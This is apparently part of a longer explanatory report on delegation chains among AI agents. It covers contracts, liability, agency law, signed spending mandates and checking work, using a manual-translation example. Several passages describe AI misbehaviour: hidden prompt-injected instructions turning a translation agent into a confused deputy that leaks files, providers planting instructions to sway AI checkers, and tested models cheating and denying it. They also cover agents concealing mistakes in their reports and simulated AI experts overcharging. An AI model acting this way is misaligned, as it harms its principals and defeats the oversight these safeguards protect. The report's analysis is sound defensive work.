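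A flow-down clause is useful only if the translation company passes it on. *RAILS* (2026) proposes recording this by having both agents sign a new obligation whenever one hands part of a job to the other. The linked obligations show who agreed to what, and an agent's record also reflects how well it chose its subcontractors. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) would make the delegating agent liable for its subcontractor's violations and rate a chain no higher than its weakest member. A highly rated translation agent then couldn't take on safety-critical work with a poorly rated terminology agent.

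A penalty deters the translation company from a breach only if the manufacturer can prove the breach and the company can pay. Suppose keeping the manual as training data is worth $200 to the company, and the manufacturer has a 2% chance of finding out. The penalty has to exceed $10,000 to make this unprofitable, since 2% of $10,000 is $200. If the company has only $3,000, it expects to lose at most $60, however large the penalty in the contract.

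### Delegating only what someone can check

Tomašev and colleagues propose *contract-first decomposition*, a rule that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent should split the task further until each piece can be checked with an available method, such as a mathematical proof or an automated software test. The agent may have to give some pieces to people.

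This works for part of the manual. Software can confirm that every section is there, that the numbers match the original, and that the German text uses the terms in an agreed glossary. An engineer who reads German has to check the glossary itself, but checking 200 terms is much less work than checking 30,000 words. A person also has to read each safety warning.

Fitness for the tender can't be split up like this, because the evaluators judge the manual as a whole, weeks later, along with the pump and the price. Even if every sentence is correct, the evaluators may not find the maintenance intervals where they expect them.

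Under a strict reading of the rule, the manufacturer therefore can't contract out "a manual that helps us win". It can contract out a complete German text with approved terms, and decide for itself whether that text suits the tender. This seems a sensible division of labour, but it leaves the manufacturer's main goal outside the contract. Tomašev and colleagues are less strict elsewhere in the paper, where they say work that is hard to check needs either a highly trusted provider or expensive oversight.

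Splitting the text further also brings back inconsistent terms and lost context. Making payment depend on the glossary match creates what economists call a multitask problem, because the translation company will perfect the match and may save money by not having anyone read the safety chapter.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

No contract covers everything that can come up in translating a long manual. Suppose the original gives a maximum water temperature of 60 °C in chapter two and 65 °C in chapter four. The translation agent could ask which is correct, copy both figures, or pick one. If the contract doesn't mention contradictions, the agent decides under its owner's instructions. Whoever releases the payment can then accept or reject that decision. A court can make the final decision, but few companies would go to court over $1,300.

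*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points out that a payment contract on a blockchain can't assess complex work. The paper suggests using an AI judge that reads the output and the contract's constraints and returns a pass or fail. Such a judge would have to decide how to handle the two temperatures, so the parties should agree on its model and instructions beforehand.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) deals with assumptions that both sides make but can't prove. Before signing, they can list each assumption, the evidence for it, who answers for it, and what happens if it is false. In the manual's case, one assumption would be that the terminology company's German terms are correct. Listing it helps settle who pays if the terms are wrong, though it doesn't make them more reliable.

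### Supplier or agent in the legal sense

The law fills gaps differently for a supplier than for a legal agent, a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else (the principal) and under their control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) relies on the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of American case law. A legal agent has to interpret unclear instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes has to ask.

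A legal agent also owes a *duty of loyalty*, which means acting for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. The agent may not profit secretly from the job, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's confidential information for its own purposes. If the translation company owed this duty, training a model on the manual would be a breach even if the contract never mentioned training.

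In an example from Riedl and Desai, someone sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. If the agent finds them for $9,000, it is not allowed to keep the difference. But a supplier that quotes $1,300 for a translation and produces it for $300 may keep the other $1,000.

A *subagent* is a person whom an agent appoints to do part of its work for the principal. The agent is responsible for the subagent's conduct. An agent normally can't appoint a subagent, but Kolt describes two exceptions. One is when the agent reasonably believes, because of something the principal has said or done, that the principal consents. The other is an emergency in which the agent can't reach the principal and has to protect the principal's interests. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise treats authorisation as the decisive question when one AI agent passes part of a task to another.

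An *independent contractor* promises a result and controls how it does the work. Some, such as lawyers, are also legal agents, but many are only suppliers. The translation company looks like a supplier, because it signs nothing on the manufacturer's behalf and chooses its own model and methods. A company that hired translators in the manufacturer's name would be closer to an agent. The Restatement acknowledges that such roles are often unclear and can change during a deal.

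The translation company therefore probably owes the manufacturer what the contract and general law require, but no loyalty. The terminology company owes the manufacturer even less, since its customer is the translation company. A supplier, unlike an agent, can usually subcontract unless the contract forbids it, though it remains responsible for the result. If the manufacturer wants loyalty, it has to write that into the contract, for instance by requiring the translation company to ask about contradictions and disclose any ties to other pump makers.

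All this assumes that the manufacturer is the customer. If the company behind the first agent places the order in its own name, the translation company owes its contractual duties to that company instead. Riedl and Desai point out that agency law encourages agents to disclose whom they act for, so that liability falls on the right party. A manufacturer with a secret tender would rather not be named, so a service that certifies buyers and keeps their names sealed becomes more useful.

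### Can agency law govern the software itself?

Kolt thinks agency law is good at identifying the problems with AI agents, such as hidden information, unclear authority and divided loyalty, but doubts that the law's usual remedies will work, because software doesn't respond to pay as people do and can act too fast for people to monitor. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid rather than rules to impose on software. They would use an agent's interfaces to limit what it can do, and want developers to include loyalty and conflicts of interest in alignment training.

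In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues object that agency law assumes one principal and one agent at each link. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer who built the agent, and the user. The user has no contract with most of these companies and can't see their instructions to the agent. In *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, Lee similarly argues that developers keep influencing an agent while it supposedly acts for the user.

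Cheong and colleagues add that an AI agent often can't tell who is instructing it. They cite a case in which an agent disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive data after someone other than its owner called the request urgent. Liability can't deter an AI agent, because it has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for drafting the Restatement, regards an AI agent as a tool, not as the legal agent of its developer or user. In *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, Mik (2026) explains that legal agency requires two persons and that an agent must have its own assets to pay for the losses it causes. DeMott would still borrow the idea of *apparent authority*, under which a deal binds a principal whose conduct led the other side to believe that the agent had authority. Mik doubts that this is necessary, since a company is liable for its tools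 anyway, and expects apparent authority to be harder to apply when two AI agents deal with each other, as they do here.

Treating AI agents as legal agents could also disadvantage their owners, because the law generally assumes that a principal knows what its agent knows. Under this rule, if the translation agent's log showed that it noticed a doubtful pressure limit and carried on, the translation company couldn't plead ignorance. Mik is wary of extending the rule to software, because it is difficult to establish what a model "knows".

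The dispute matters less for a hired agent than for the first agent. None of these scholars expects the software to pay for its own mistakes. If one company has promised the result, the manufacturer doesn't need to work out who shaped the translation agent's behaviour. But the company that supplies the first agent offers to act for the manufacturer, so a duty of loyalty would fit it well. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that such a company should be the legal agent and take full responsibility for what its software does. It also warns that providers often use their terms of service to cap their liability.

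### The rules in force in late 2026

Two AI agents can make a binding contract in the United States. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed the terms, and ordinary law governs the terms (Code of Virginia, *Automated transactions*). Forty-nine states have adopted the act, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 also protects such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind (TinyFish, *The load bearing word*).

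The outcome is less clear when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the first agent agrees to pay $2,300 despite the $2,000 limit. A human agent might have to pay the extra $300, but software can't, so the manufacturer has to pay it or dispute the contract. If the manufacturer uses the translation, a court might treat this as *ratification*, the later approval of an unauthorised deal. According to Forkast, the American Arbitration Association has warned that ratification could bind companies to deals their agents made outside the intended limits.

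The rules on electronic mistakes probably wouldn't help with a bad translation, because they concern how the parties made the deal, and a mistranslation is a fault in the work. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) discusses the rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets a person reverse some transactions if the other side's system gave them no chance to correct an error. A separate Virginia law on computer information lets a court grant relief if the agents' dealings resulted from fraud or an electronic mistake (Code of Virginia, *Offer and acceptance; electronic agents*).

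The best-known decision on an AI system's errors is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from 2024. A man booked a flight after a death in his family, and the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected that argument. It also held that customers needn't check one part of a website against another, as *When your agent promises something that is not true* (Vonk, 2026) recounts.

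*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision about a company's statement to a consumer, and it doesn't bind other courts. Still, American authorities seem to be moving in the same direction. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors. In the Perplexity case, the appeals court reasoned that the user, not the assistant's developer, was accessing Amazon.

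The European Union has no special liability law for AI. As Darapaneni and colleagues note, the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposal for one. The revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault and eases the burden of proof for claimants who lack access to the evidence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and only people, not companies, can claim under it.

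### One wrong safety limit

Suppose the original manual gives a maximum working pressure of 10 bar and a test pressure of 15 bar. The terminology company's agent swaps the two German terms, *Betriebsdruck* (working pressure) and *Prüfdruck* (test pressure), in its glossary. The translation agent uses the glossary, and the reviewer misses the mistake. The text passes the automated checks because every number is there and every term matches the glossary. Months later, a technician at a German plant runs a pump at 15 bar. A seal bursts, injures the technician and causes $80,000 of damage to the plant.

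| Who sues whom | For what | What may stop the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The technician sues the manufacturer | Injury from a product with wrong instructions | The manufacturer's assets and insurance |
| The plant's owner sues the manufacturer | Breach of the sales contract | The terms of sale, and the manufacturer's assets |
| The manufacturer sues the translation company | Breach of the translation contract | A liability cap, or a company with no money |
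| The manufacturer sues the terminology company | Negligence, or a clause it can enforce directly | Often no contract, and courts are reluctant to award purely financial losses for negligence |
| The translation company sues the terminology company | Breach of the subcontract | A cap at a very small fee |
| The manufacturer sues the first agent's supplier | Careless choice of provider | Terms of service, and little proof |

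The manufacturer could also try to sue the marketplace operator or the developer of the terminology agent's model. But the operator only introduced the parties, and the developer has no contract with the manufacturer. Cheong and colleagues expect causation to be hard to prove when so many companies shape an agent's behaviour. Signed records like those in *RAILS* would help, because they could show that the translation agent received the glossary with the terms already swapped. If the manufacturer had supplied the faulty glossary itself, its claim against the translation company would be much weaker. *Acting with AI* (2026) similarly proposes that, when a person and an AI system plan work together, liability should depend on a control test courts already use for independent contractors.

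Leaving the technician's claim aside, suppose the manufacturer pays the plant's owner $80,000 and tries to recover it from the translation company:

| Translation company's position | Manufacturer recovers | Manufacturer's loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract caps liability at the $1,300 fee | $1,300 | $78,700 |
| No cap, but the company has only $10,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| No cap, and insurance covers up to $100,000 | $80,000 | $0 |

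These figures leave out legal costs. If the terminology company charged $60 and capped its liability at that amount, the translation company can recover only $60, even though the terminology company made the original mistake. The translation company therefore has good reason to refuse unlimited liability or to charge more for it. If one such job in a thousand causes $80,000 of damage, the expected cost is $80 per job, and an insurer would charge somewhat more. That is still cheap for a manufacturer that would otherwise risk losing $78,700.

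*Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests placing liability on the party that can best prevent, monitor or control the risk, and possibly requiring high-risk providers to carry insurance or post a bond. For the swapped terms, that party is probably the terminology company, and next the translation company, which could have checked the glossary against a German standard. A bond would matter most for the terminology company, which has little reason to keep $80,000 in reserve for a $60 job.

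Recovery may stop even earlier if no company stands behind the hired agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) points out that an agent with a wallet can't be held responsible under American law. Some scholars would solve this by making AI agents legal persons. Shruti Rajagopalan replies, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), that corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question and replace. An AI agent may have no such person behind it.

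On an open registry, the manufacturer may know the other party only by a wallet address, and the wallet may hold just $40. Before its agent shares the manual, the manufacturer should therefore require a registered company name and proof of insurance for both the other party and the terminology company. That would probably exclude many of the cheapest listings.

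## Limiting the authority that is passed along

The contract gives the manufacturer a claim after something goes wrong, but software can prevent some of these problems. If the translation agent can't open the tender documents, it can't leak them, and if the payment firm refuses any charge above $1,100, a faulty agent can't spend more. Limits like these must also apply to the terminology company, which the manufacturer doesn't deal with directly.

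### What passes between two agents

When one agent hires another, they exchange proof of identity, messages about the job, permission to use files or money, and payment. No single protocol covers all of this.

The agents exchange messages through Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026. In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). The translation agent lists its skills and connection instructions in an *Agent Card*, a file at a fixed address on its website. The first agent sends a message, and the translation agent opens a task whose status moves from "submitted" to "working" and then to "completed" or "failed".

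The first agent sees the status and the finished file, but not the translation agent's model, memory or tools. This lets companies work together without opening their systems to each other. But the translation agent sets the status itself, so the first agent can't tell from "completed" whether a person reviewed the German, or from "working" whether part of the job has gone to another company.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which belongs to the same foundation, connects an agent to tools and data. The translation agent might use MCP to search a glossary and A2A to hire the terminology company's agent. Neither protocol defines what an agent may do on someone else's behalf, as *AAP* (2026) points out. *AAP* is one of many drafts before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards.

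Permission usually comes through OAuth, the standard that lets an app read someone's calendar without knowing their password. The app gets a *token*, a digital pass with a fixed list of permissions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that this suits an app with a few known actions better than an agent that passes work on, because a token can't be changed once issued and every hand-over needs another one. OAuth can record who acted for whom, but the IETF's *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (2026) notes that the record leaves out the limits that applied at each step. The login server writes this record, and the agent that passed the work on doesn't sign it.

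x402 lets an agent pay from a crypto wallet. The wallet's signature authorises the payment but doesn't show what the owner wanted to buy, so the main limit is how much money the owner puts in the wallet. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds signed mandates as evidence of what the owner wanted to buy. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, which is developing it further. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample purchases by card and through x402.

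Standards for identity and permission across companies are less advanced. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) mentions several dozen drafts by individuals. By September, an IETF working group had adopted one of the broader drafts, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). At the end of August, *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) still found no widely used mechanism that both lets one company independently check authority that began at another company and narrowed at every step, and supports cancellation and a joint audit.

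### From $2,000 to $200

A *mandate* is a signed, machine-readable statement of what an agent may do for its principal. The manufacturer signs it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature and detect later changes. The mandate also contains the first agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the first agent's secret key.

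The translation company would normally pay the terminology company out of its fee, which requires no authority from the manufacturer. But suppose the manufacturer wants to pay for the terminology check itself so that it can see what the subcontractor gets. In the economic models, seeing that payment was one way to keep an extra tier from costing anything. The agreed price this time is $1,100, a $900 fee plus $200 for the check.

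| | Manufacturer authorises first agent | First agent authorises translation agent | Translation agent approves one order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending limit | $2,000 | $1,100 | $200 |
| Who may receive money | Any registered, insured company | The translation and terminology companies | The terminology company |
| Purpose | A German manual | The translation, with its terminology check | The terminology check |
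| Files | The whole manual | The text sent out for translation | A list of parts and limits |
| Duration | Seven days | Five days | Two days |
| Further hand-overs | Two | One | None |

The authority in each column lies within the authority to its left. This is *attenuation*, the rule that an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds. As sets of permitted actions, A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁. The second mandate must list the terminology company as a recipient, even though the first agent is hiring only the translation company. If it listed only the translation company, the $200 order would widen the authority, and the payment firm should refuse the order.

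Attenuation limits each order but not their total. Six orders of $200 would each fit within $1,100, but together they would cost $1,200. Someone therefore has to keep a running total, preferably the payment firm, because a faulty agent might lose count. AP2's current rules for items don't support spreading one mandate over several orders, so the first agent would probably sign one mandate for the $900 fee and another for the $200 check.

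Software can easily compare amounts and dates, but has a harder time telling whether a terminology check is part of a translation. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that there is no general way to rank permissions from wide to narrow, so each field has to define its own ranking. AP2 lets developers add new kinds of limits, but each needs an exact procedure for checking it, and AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a checker to reject any limit it doesn't recognise. Nobody can write an exact procedure for checking "suitable for the tender". AP2's existing rule for items compares product numbers, which works well for a pair of shoes but can't distinguish a good translation from a bad one if both have the same number.

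### The purchase step by step

AP2 covers most of the $200 order. It treats the terminology company as the seller, and a *credential provider*, such as a wallet company, supplies the means of payment.

1. The first agent drafts the $2,000 mandate. An employee reads it on a *trusted surface*, a screen run by ordinary software without a language model, and approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The software then signs it.
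2. The first agent signs the narrower $1,100 mandate, which contains the translation agent's public key. It links this mandate to the first one with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text.
3. The translation agent requests the terminology check, and the terminology company returns a signed order for $200.
4. The translation agent signs a *closed* mandate, which applies only to that order. The two earlier mandates are *open*, because they set limits without naming a particular order.
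5. The credential provider checks the signatures back to the manufacturer and compares the payment with every limit. If everything fits, it issues a payment token for this order.
6. The terminology company checks that this is the order it signed and that the mandates allow the purchase. Its payment processor then checks that the token belongs to the order.
7. The terminology company and the processor return signed receipts, which the parties can use as evidence in a dispute.

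All these checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model to talk to customers. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats an agent as a possible attacker, so the agent's own claims aren't enough.

Step 2 isn't part of AP2 yet. According to the specification, passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another is possible in principle but outside its scope. *Delegate SD-JWT* (Oliver, 2026) describes the signature format that AP2 uses, which does allow it. The key named in one mandate signs the next, and the final checker has to verify every link. For now, it is simpler to treat the translation company as the seller. The first agent then signs a closed mandate for $1,100, and the translation company pays its subcontractor itself.

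AP2 also lets the first agent's supplier sign for the manufacturer in step 1, once an employee has agreed. Sellers must then trust that the supplier obtained consent. The supplier might have a deal with a marketplace, so the manufacturer may prefer AP2's other option, in which an outside issuer that sellers trust vouches for the screen where the employee approves.

The chain can also reveal the spending limit that the first agent kept secret while bargaining. The credential provider has to see the $2,000 limit to confirm that $1,100 is within it, and the translation agent may have to carry the document that states the limit. The format can hide details that a checker doesn't need, such as the names of other permitted sellers, but not the limit. The manufacturer can avoid the problem by signing a new $1,100 mandate once the price is settled.

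### Conditions, expiry and cancellation

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six types of delegation, which an agent can often combine:

| Type | Example for the manual |
| --- | --- |
| Full | The translation agent may do anything the manufacturer could |
| Scoped | It may read only the text it is translating |
| Conditional | It may read the text only on servers in the EU |
| Depth-bounded | It may involve the terminology company, which may involve nobody else |
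| Temporal | Its access ends after five days |
| Group | Paying the $900 fee requires approval from both the first agent and an employee |

Full delegation amounts to impersonation, and the manual doesn't require it. Ibrahim and Li use a number K to limit how many more times authority can be handed over, so K = 0 forbids any further hand-over and K = 1 allows one. The manufacturer sets K = 2 for the first agent, and the limit falls by one at each step. Because K limits only hand-overs of authority, an employee of the terminology company could still paste the parts list into another company's chatbot, which needs no mandate to read it.

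Conditions on an agent's authority must also still apply after each hand-over. Reece wants any requirement for human approval to be part of the authority, so that an agent in the middle can't drop it. The developers of two systems reported this summer that theirs couldn't yet do this. Reece has a third system that reportedly meets all the requirements, but Reece hasn't published the details.

Some software uses up a person's approval while checking a request, even if it then refuses the request. An attacker could submit requests that almost match an approved payment, making the person approve the same payment again and again. Reece proposes using up an approval only when the action goes ahead.

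An expiry date is the simplest way to end authority, because every checker can read it. The date should leave enough time for the work to be accepted. If checking the German translation takes until day six, the translation agent's five-day mandate will have run out. The first agent can then sign a new one, since its own authority lasts seven days.

*Revocation*, cancelling authority before it expires, is harder across companies. Oliver notes that someone who has passed on authority can't easily notify every possible checker that it has been cancelled. Reece prefers checkers to use stored lists of cancelled mandates, because contacting the manufacturer each time would cause delays and show it when and where the agents use their authority. But if a payment firm accepts lists up to an hour old, a mandate cancelled at 10:00 might still work until 11:00.

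Sweeney instead proposes a central server that holds the passwords and carries out permitted actions for the agents, which never see them. Cancelling the first authority then cancels everything that depends on it. The agents' tokens last at most an hour, and preferably 15 minutes. A five-day job would need about 480 15-minute tokens, which software can handle easily. However, both companies would depend on the server.

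Ibrahim and Li's system also reacts quickly, because it checks a live record at each request of who has authorised whom. But it relies on a central authority that all the agents can reach, which is easier to arrange inside one company than among strangers on a marketplace. None of these methods can take back a text that the translation agent has already downloaded.

### What a valid chain proves

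If every check succeeds, the credential provider knows that the manufacturer's key authorised the first agent's key to spend up to $2,000, that the first agent's key authorised the translation agent's key to spend up to $1,100, and that the translation agent's key approved this $200 order. It also knows that nobody has altered these statements. This settles many disputes over who authorised what, but the legal effect of a mandate depends on the contract and the applicable law.

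But the signatures identify only keys, so somebody still has to establish which company owns each one. Reece considers this first step unavoidable, but two companies that keep working together don't have to repeat it for every job. The company registration and proof of insurance that the manufacturer needs for liability would also help establish who owns a key.

A signature is also weak evidence of what the employee understood. It can prove which text the employee approved, and a well-designed system might show that the screen displayed that text, but not that the employee read it carefully.

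A valid chain also doesn't show that an order served the manufacturer's purpose. Suppose the terminology company belongs to the same group as the translation company, and the manual doesn't need a separate check. The translation agent can still place the $200 order, and every signature will be valid. The mandate then helps the manufacturer trace the money, but it doesn't prevent the conflict of interest.

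Free-text instructions raise a similar problem. A hash can show that the terminology company received the manufacturer's brief unaltered, but not that its model understood the brief as intended. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* reports earlier tests in which nine leading models received instructions shortened to different degrees. The models broke constraints most often when the instructions were of medium length, about 27 words. They also lost track of constraints more than they lost the meaning of the content.

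Some signed chains are false. Sweeney describes a flaw in OAuth's rules for exchanging tokens. The flaw, which became public on a mailing list in February 2026, lets a compromised agent in the middle of a chain submit two tokens from different jobs, and the server then signs a record of a hand-over that never took place. For example, the record might show the terminology company working for the manufacturer when it had been working for a rival. Because the flaw is in the rules, software that follows them correctly can still produce a false record. Sweeney proposes a signed receipt for every hand-over, while Oliver's format ties each signature to the one before it.

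### The confused deputy

Even when the chain of delegation is genuine, someone may trick an agent into using its authority for the wrong person. Security researchers call such an agent a *confused deputy*.

Suppose the translation agent works for two pump makers and has permission to read both companies' files. A document from the rival contains a hidden instruction to copy technical terms from "the other pump manual". The agent opens the manufacturer's manual and copies parts of it into the rival's translation. It has permission to read the manual, but not on the rival's behalf. In Liu's negotiation tests, the models sometimes followed hidden instructions from the other side, which suggests that the risk is real.

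Reece proposes checking, for every action, both whether the agent may take that kind of action and whether the customer it is working for is entitled to the file involved. When the agent works for the rival, its requests carry the rival's identity, so the file server blocks access to the manufacturer's manual. Every company in the chain must pass this identity on, and no agent in the middle may change it. For a secret tender, the identity could be a code from a service that certifies buyers and keeps their names secret.

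Giving the translation agent all of the manufacturer's permissions would be worse, because anyone who took over the agent could do whatever the manufacturer can. The agent also shouldn't have any access that doesn't depend on its mandate. If an employee once gave it a password to the file server, it could open the tender documents without presenting a mandate. The mandate would still pass every check, but it would no longer limit what the agent can do.

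The double check doesn't help when the trick stays within one customer's job. If a hidden instruction in the manual leads the agent to order an unnecessary terminology check, the order passes because the customer, the seller and the amount are all permitted. The spending limit caps the loss at $200, but only checking the order's purpose could prevent it.

### The weakest-agent rule

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* assigns each agent a tier based on three tests, which cover keeping to constraints, rejecting invented facts, and responding to pressure in ethical dilemmas. An agent's lowest result sets its tier, and the lowest tier in a chain applies to the whole chain. If the first agent is at tier 4, a translation agent at tier 3 and a terminology agent at tier 1, the chain may take on only tier 1 work.

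The paper proves that a group of agents can't reach a higher tier by combining their strengths. The proof is sound but follows almost directly from taking the minimum. It applies only to agents that the chain discloses, so a translation agent that secretly uses a cheaper subcontractor keeps its rating.

The rule is too lenient with chains of agents, because it rates a chain as highly as a single agent. If three agents each keep to the constraints 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three do so only about 86% of the time. The tests also measure how a model behaves, not what its owner wants, so an agent with top marks may belong to a company that keeps the manual for training.

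For spending, the rule can be too strict. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the terminology agent wastes its $200, and a 2% chance that the translation agent wastes its $1,100. The expected losses are $20 and $22, so the terminology agent is slightly less risky because of its narrower mandate, even though it is five times as likely to fail.

However, a spending limit doesn't cap the damage from bad work. In the earlier example, two swapped pressure terms in a glossary led to $80,000 of damage, and a $200 mandate would not have prevented it. The weakest-agent rule makes more sense for such work, where one agent's mistake passes through the others unnoticed. If an engineer checks the glossary against a German standard before anyone uses it, a weak terminology agent matters much less.

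## Checking the work that comes back

On Friday at noon, the translation agent delivers the German file and marks the job "completed". Bids close that evening. The first agent has to decide whether the file is good enough to use and whether to release the $1,300. The signed mandates and the payment record can't settle this. *RAILS* points out that a payment system moves money without establishing whether anyone delivered the service.

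### Four ways to check

The first agent can inspect the result, watch the process, pay a third party, or require a cryptographic proof.

Software can inspect the result for a few cents, but it would miss the swapped pressure terms. A German engineer would probably catch them for about $150. Even the engineer can't tell from the file whether the owner kept a copy of the manual for training.

An AI model could read the German for much less, but Tomašev and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider can hide instructions in its work for an AI checker to approve it. The first agent should therefore extract the visible text from the provider's file and give only that to the checker.

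Watching the process can reveal a problem while there is still time to fix it. The translation agent could report each finished chapter and each review. Its owner may not want to share its logs, though, because they can contain trade secrets or other customers' data. The reports may also be false, since the agent's own software writes them.

The model's written reasoning is more revealing, if the owner shares it. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding that 72% of cheating episodes included an explicit rationale in the model's reasoning. The other 28% did not, and models often presented the cheating as legitimate problem-solving. Asking the agent directly is less reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the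 UK tested for cheating cheated*).

A third party with no ties to the seller, such as another translation company, can judge the German, but it charges a fee and is one more company that could leak the tender. Tomašev and colleagues also describe a scheme in which several agents judge the work and those in the majority share a reward. If three independent checkers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 90% of the time. But checkers that run on the same model will often make the same mistake, and the scheme rewards them for agreeing even when they are wrong.

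A *zero-knowledge proof* can show that a particular program produced a particular output without revealing private data. It could expose an owner who used a cheaper model than promised, a substitution an engineer might not notice. It can't show that the promised model translated well or that a person read the safety warnings. Such proofs also add delay and require extra computation, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping them for critical work.

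*Proof-Carrying Contracts* requires an agent to prove that its action complies with the contract each time it uses one of the contract's tools. In one example, a travel agency's agent tries to book the agency's partner hotel but has no valid proof, because the expert named in the contract hasn't rated that hotel. The same method could stop a translation agent from sending the manual to an unapproved company. But like the limits in a mandate, it can't enforce a requirement as vague as "a clear translation".

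### Relying on reports about a subcontractor

The first agent has no contract with the terminology company and may be unable to check it directly. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent monitor the one it hired and pass up the chain an *attestation*, a signed report of what that agent did. The translation agent might attest that the terminology check is complete, with a quality score of 0.87. The first agent then checks both the translation and the attestations that come with it.

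The signature doesn't show that the report is true. The translation agent has as much reason to be generous here as in a public rating, because a bad report could delay its payment and its owner may be liable for the mistake.

Suppose 10 of every 100 glossaries contain a serious mistake, and the translation agent notices eight of them. If it reports those eight, the first agent receives 92 favourable reports, two of them wrong. If it conceals them, the first agent receives 100, ten of them wrong. Every signature is valid either way. The manufacturer no longer has to trust the terminology company's work directly, but it has to trust the translation company to report mistakes against its own interest.

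To address this, Tomašev and colleagues want a trusted outsider to certify the translation agent's monitoring. The certifier could send the agent glossaries with planted mistakes and count how many it reports. That tests the agent's ability, but the agent may report mistakes in a test that it would conceal when its fee is at stake. Rechecking real jobs is a better test of honesty. If the agent has concealed 20 faulty glossaries, a certifier that rechecks a random 5% of all jobs has about a 64% chance of finding at least one of them.

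A certificate describes the agent's usual conduct, so it can't show that this glossary is right. The certifier may also be lenient if the translation company chooses and pays it. For the manual, the manufacturer would do better to ask for the glossary, with a source for every term, and have its own engineer check it.

### Three ways to cheat a buyer who can't judge

A *credence good* is a service whose buyer can't tell, even afterwards, whether it was the right one. Car repairs are a common example. The owner can see that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Economists distinguish three kinds of fraud:

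- *Over-treatment* means providing more than the customer needs, such as having an engineer review every caption and billing for the time.
- *Under-treatment* means providing too little, such as a machine translation of safety warnings that needed an engineer's review.
- *Overcharging* means billing for something the seller didn't do, such as a review that never took place.

With a fixed price of $1,300, extra work only costs the translation agent's owner money, so over-treatment is unlikely and under-treatment is the main danger. If the price includes a review and the owner skips it, the owner also overcharges the manufacturer.

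### A market with AI experts and AI customers

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates such a market with GPT-5.1 in every role. Four experts compete for four customers. Each customer has a small or a big problem with equal probability, and only the experts know which. A cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. The customer gains 10 if the treatment works and nothing if it doesn't, and pays either way. A customer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

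Experts post a price for each treatment before the customers choose. Erlei and Meub compared three sets of rules:

- With no rule, an expert can give either treatment and charge either price.
- With *verifiability*, the customer can see which treatment the expert gave, so overcharging is impossible.
- With *liability*, the expert must solve the problem, so under-treatment is impossible.

In theory, verifiability should make experts honest. If they charge 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, they earn 1 either way, so they have no reason to give the wrong one. Customers then gain 5 on average. With no rule, customers should expect to get the cheap treatment and be charged the higher price. Competition should push that price down to 3, leaving customers an average gain of 2.

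The researchers also varied the experts' objectives. Some experts were given none, while others were prompted to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the customer, or to maximise the combined payoff of both.

In 600 one-round markets, when no rule applied, customers avoided every kind of expert except those maximising the combined payoff, who charged very little. Liability brought all customers into the market, but experts with a selfish objective or no objective still overcharged.

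Verifiability worked less well because customers looked at prices and ignored the experts' incentives. They all bought from experts with no objective, who charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. At those prices, the experts earned more from the cheap treatment. Customers avoided selfish experts, who charged about 5 and 9 and earned the same from both treatments. They were lucky, because the selfish experts cheated anyway.

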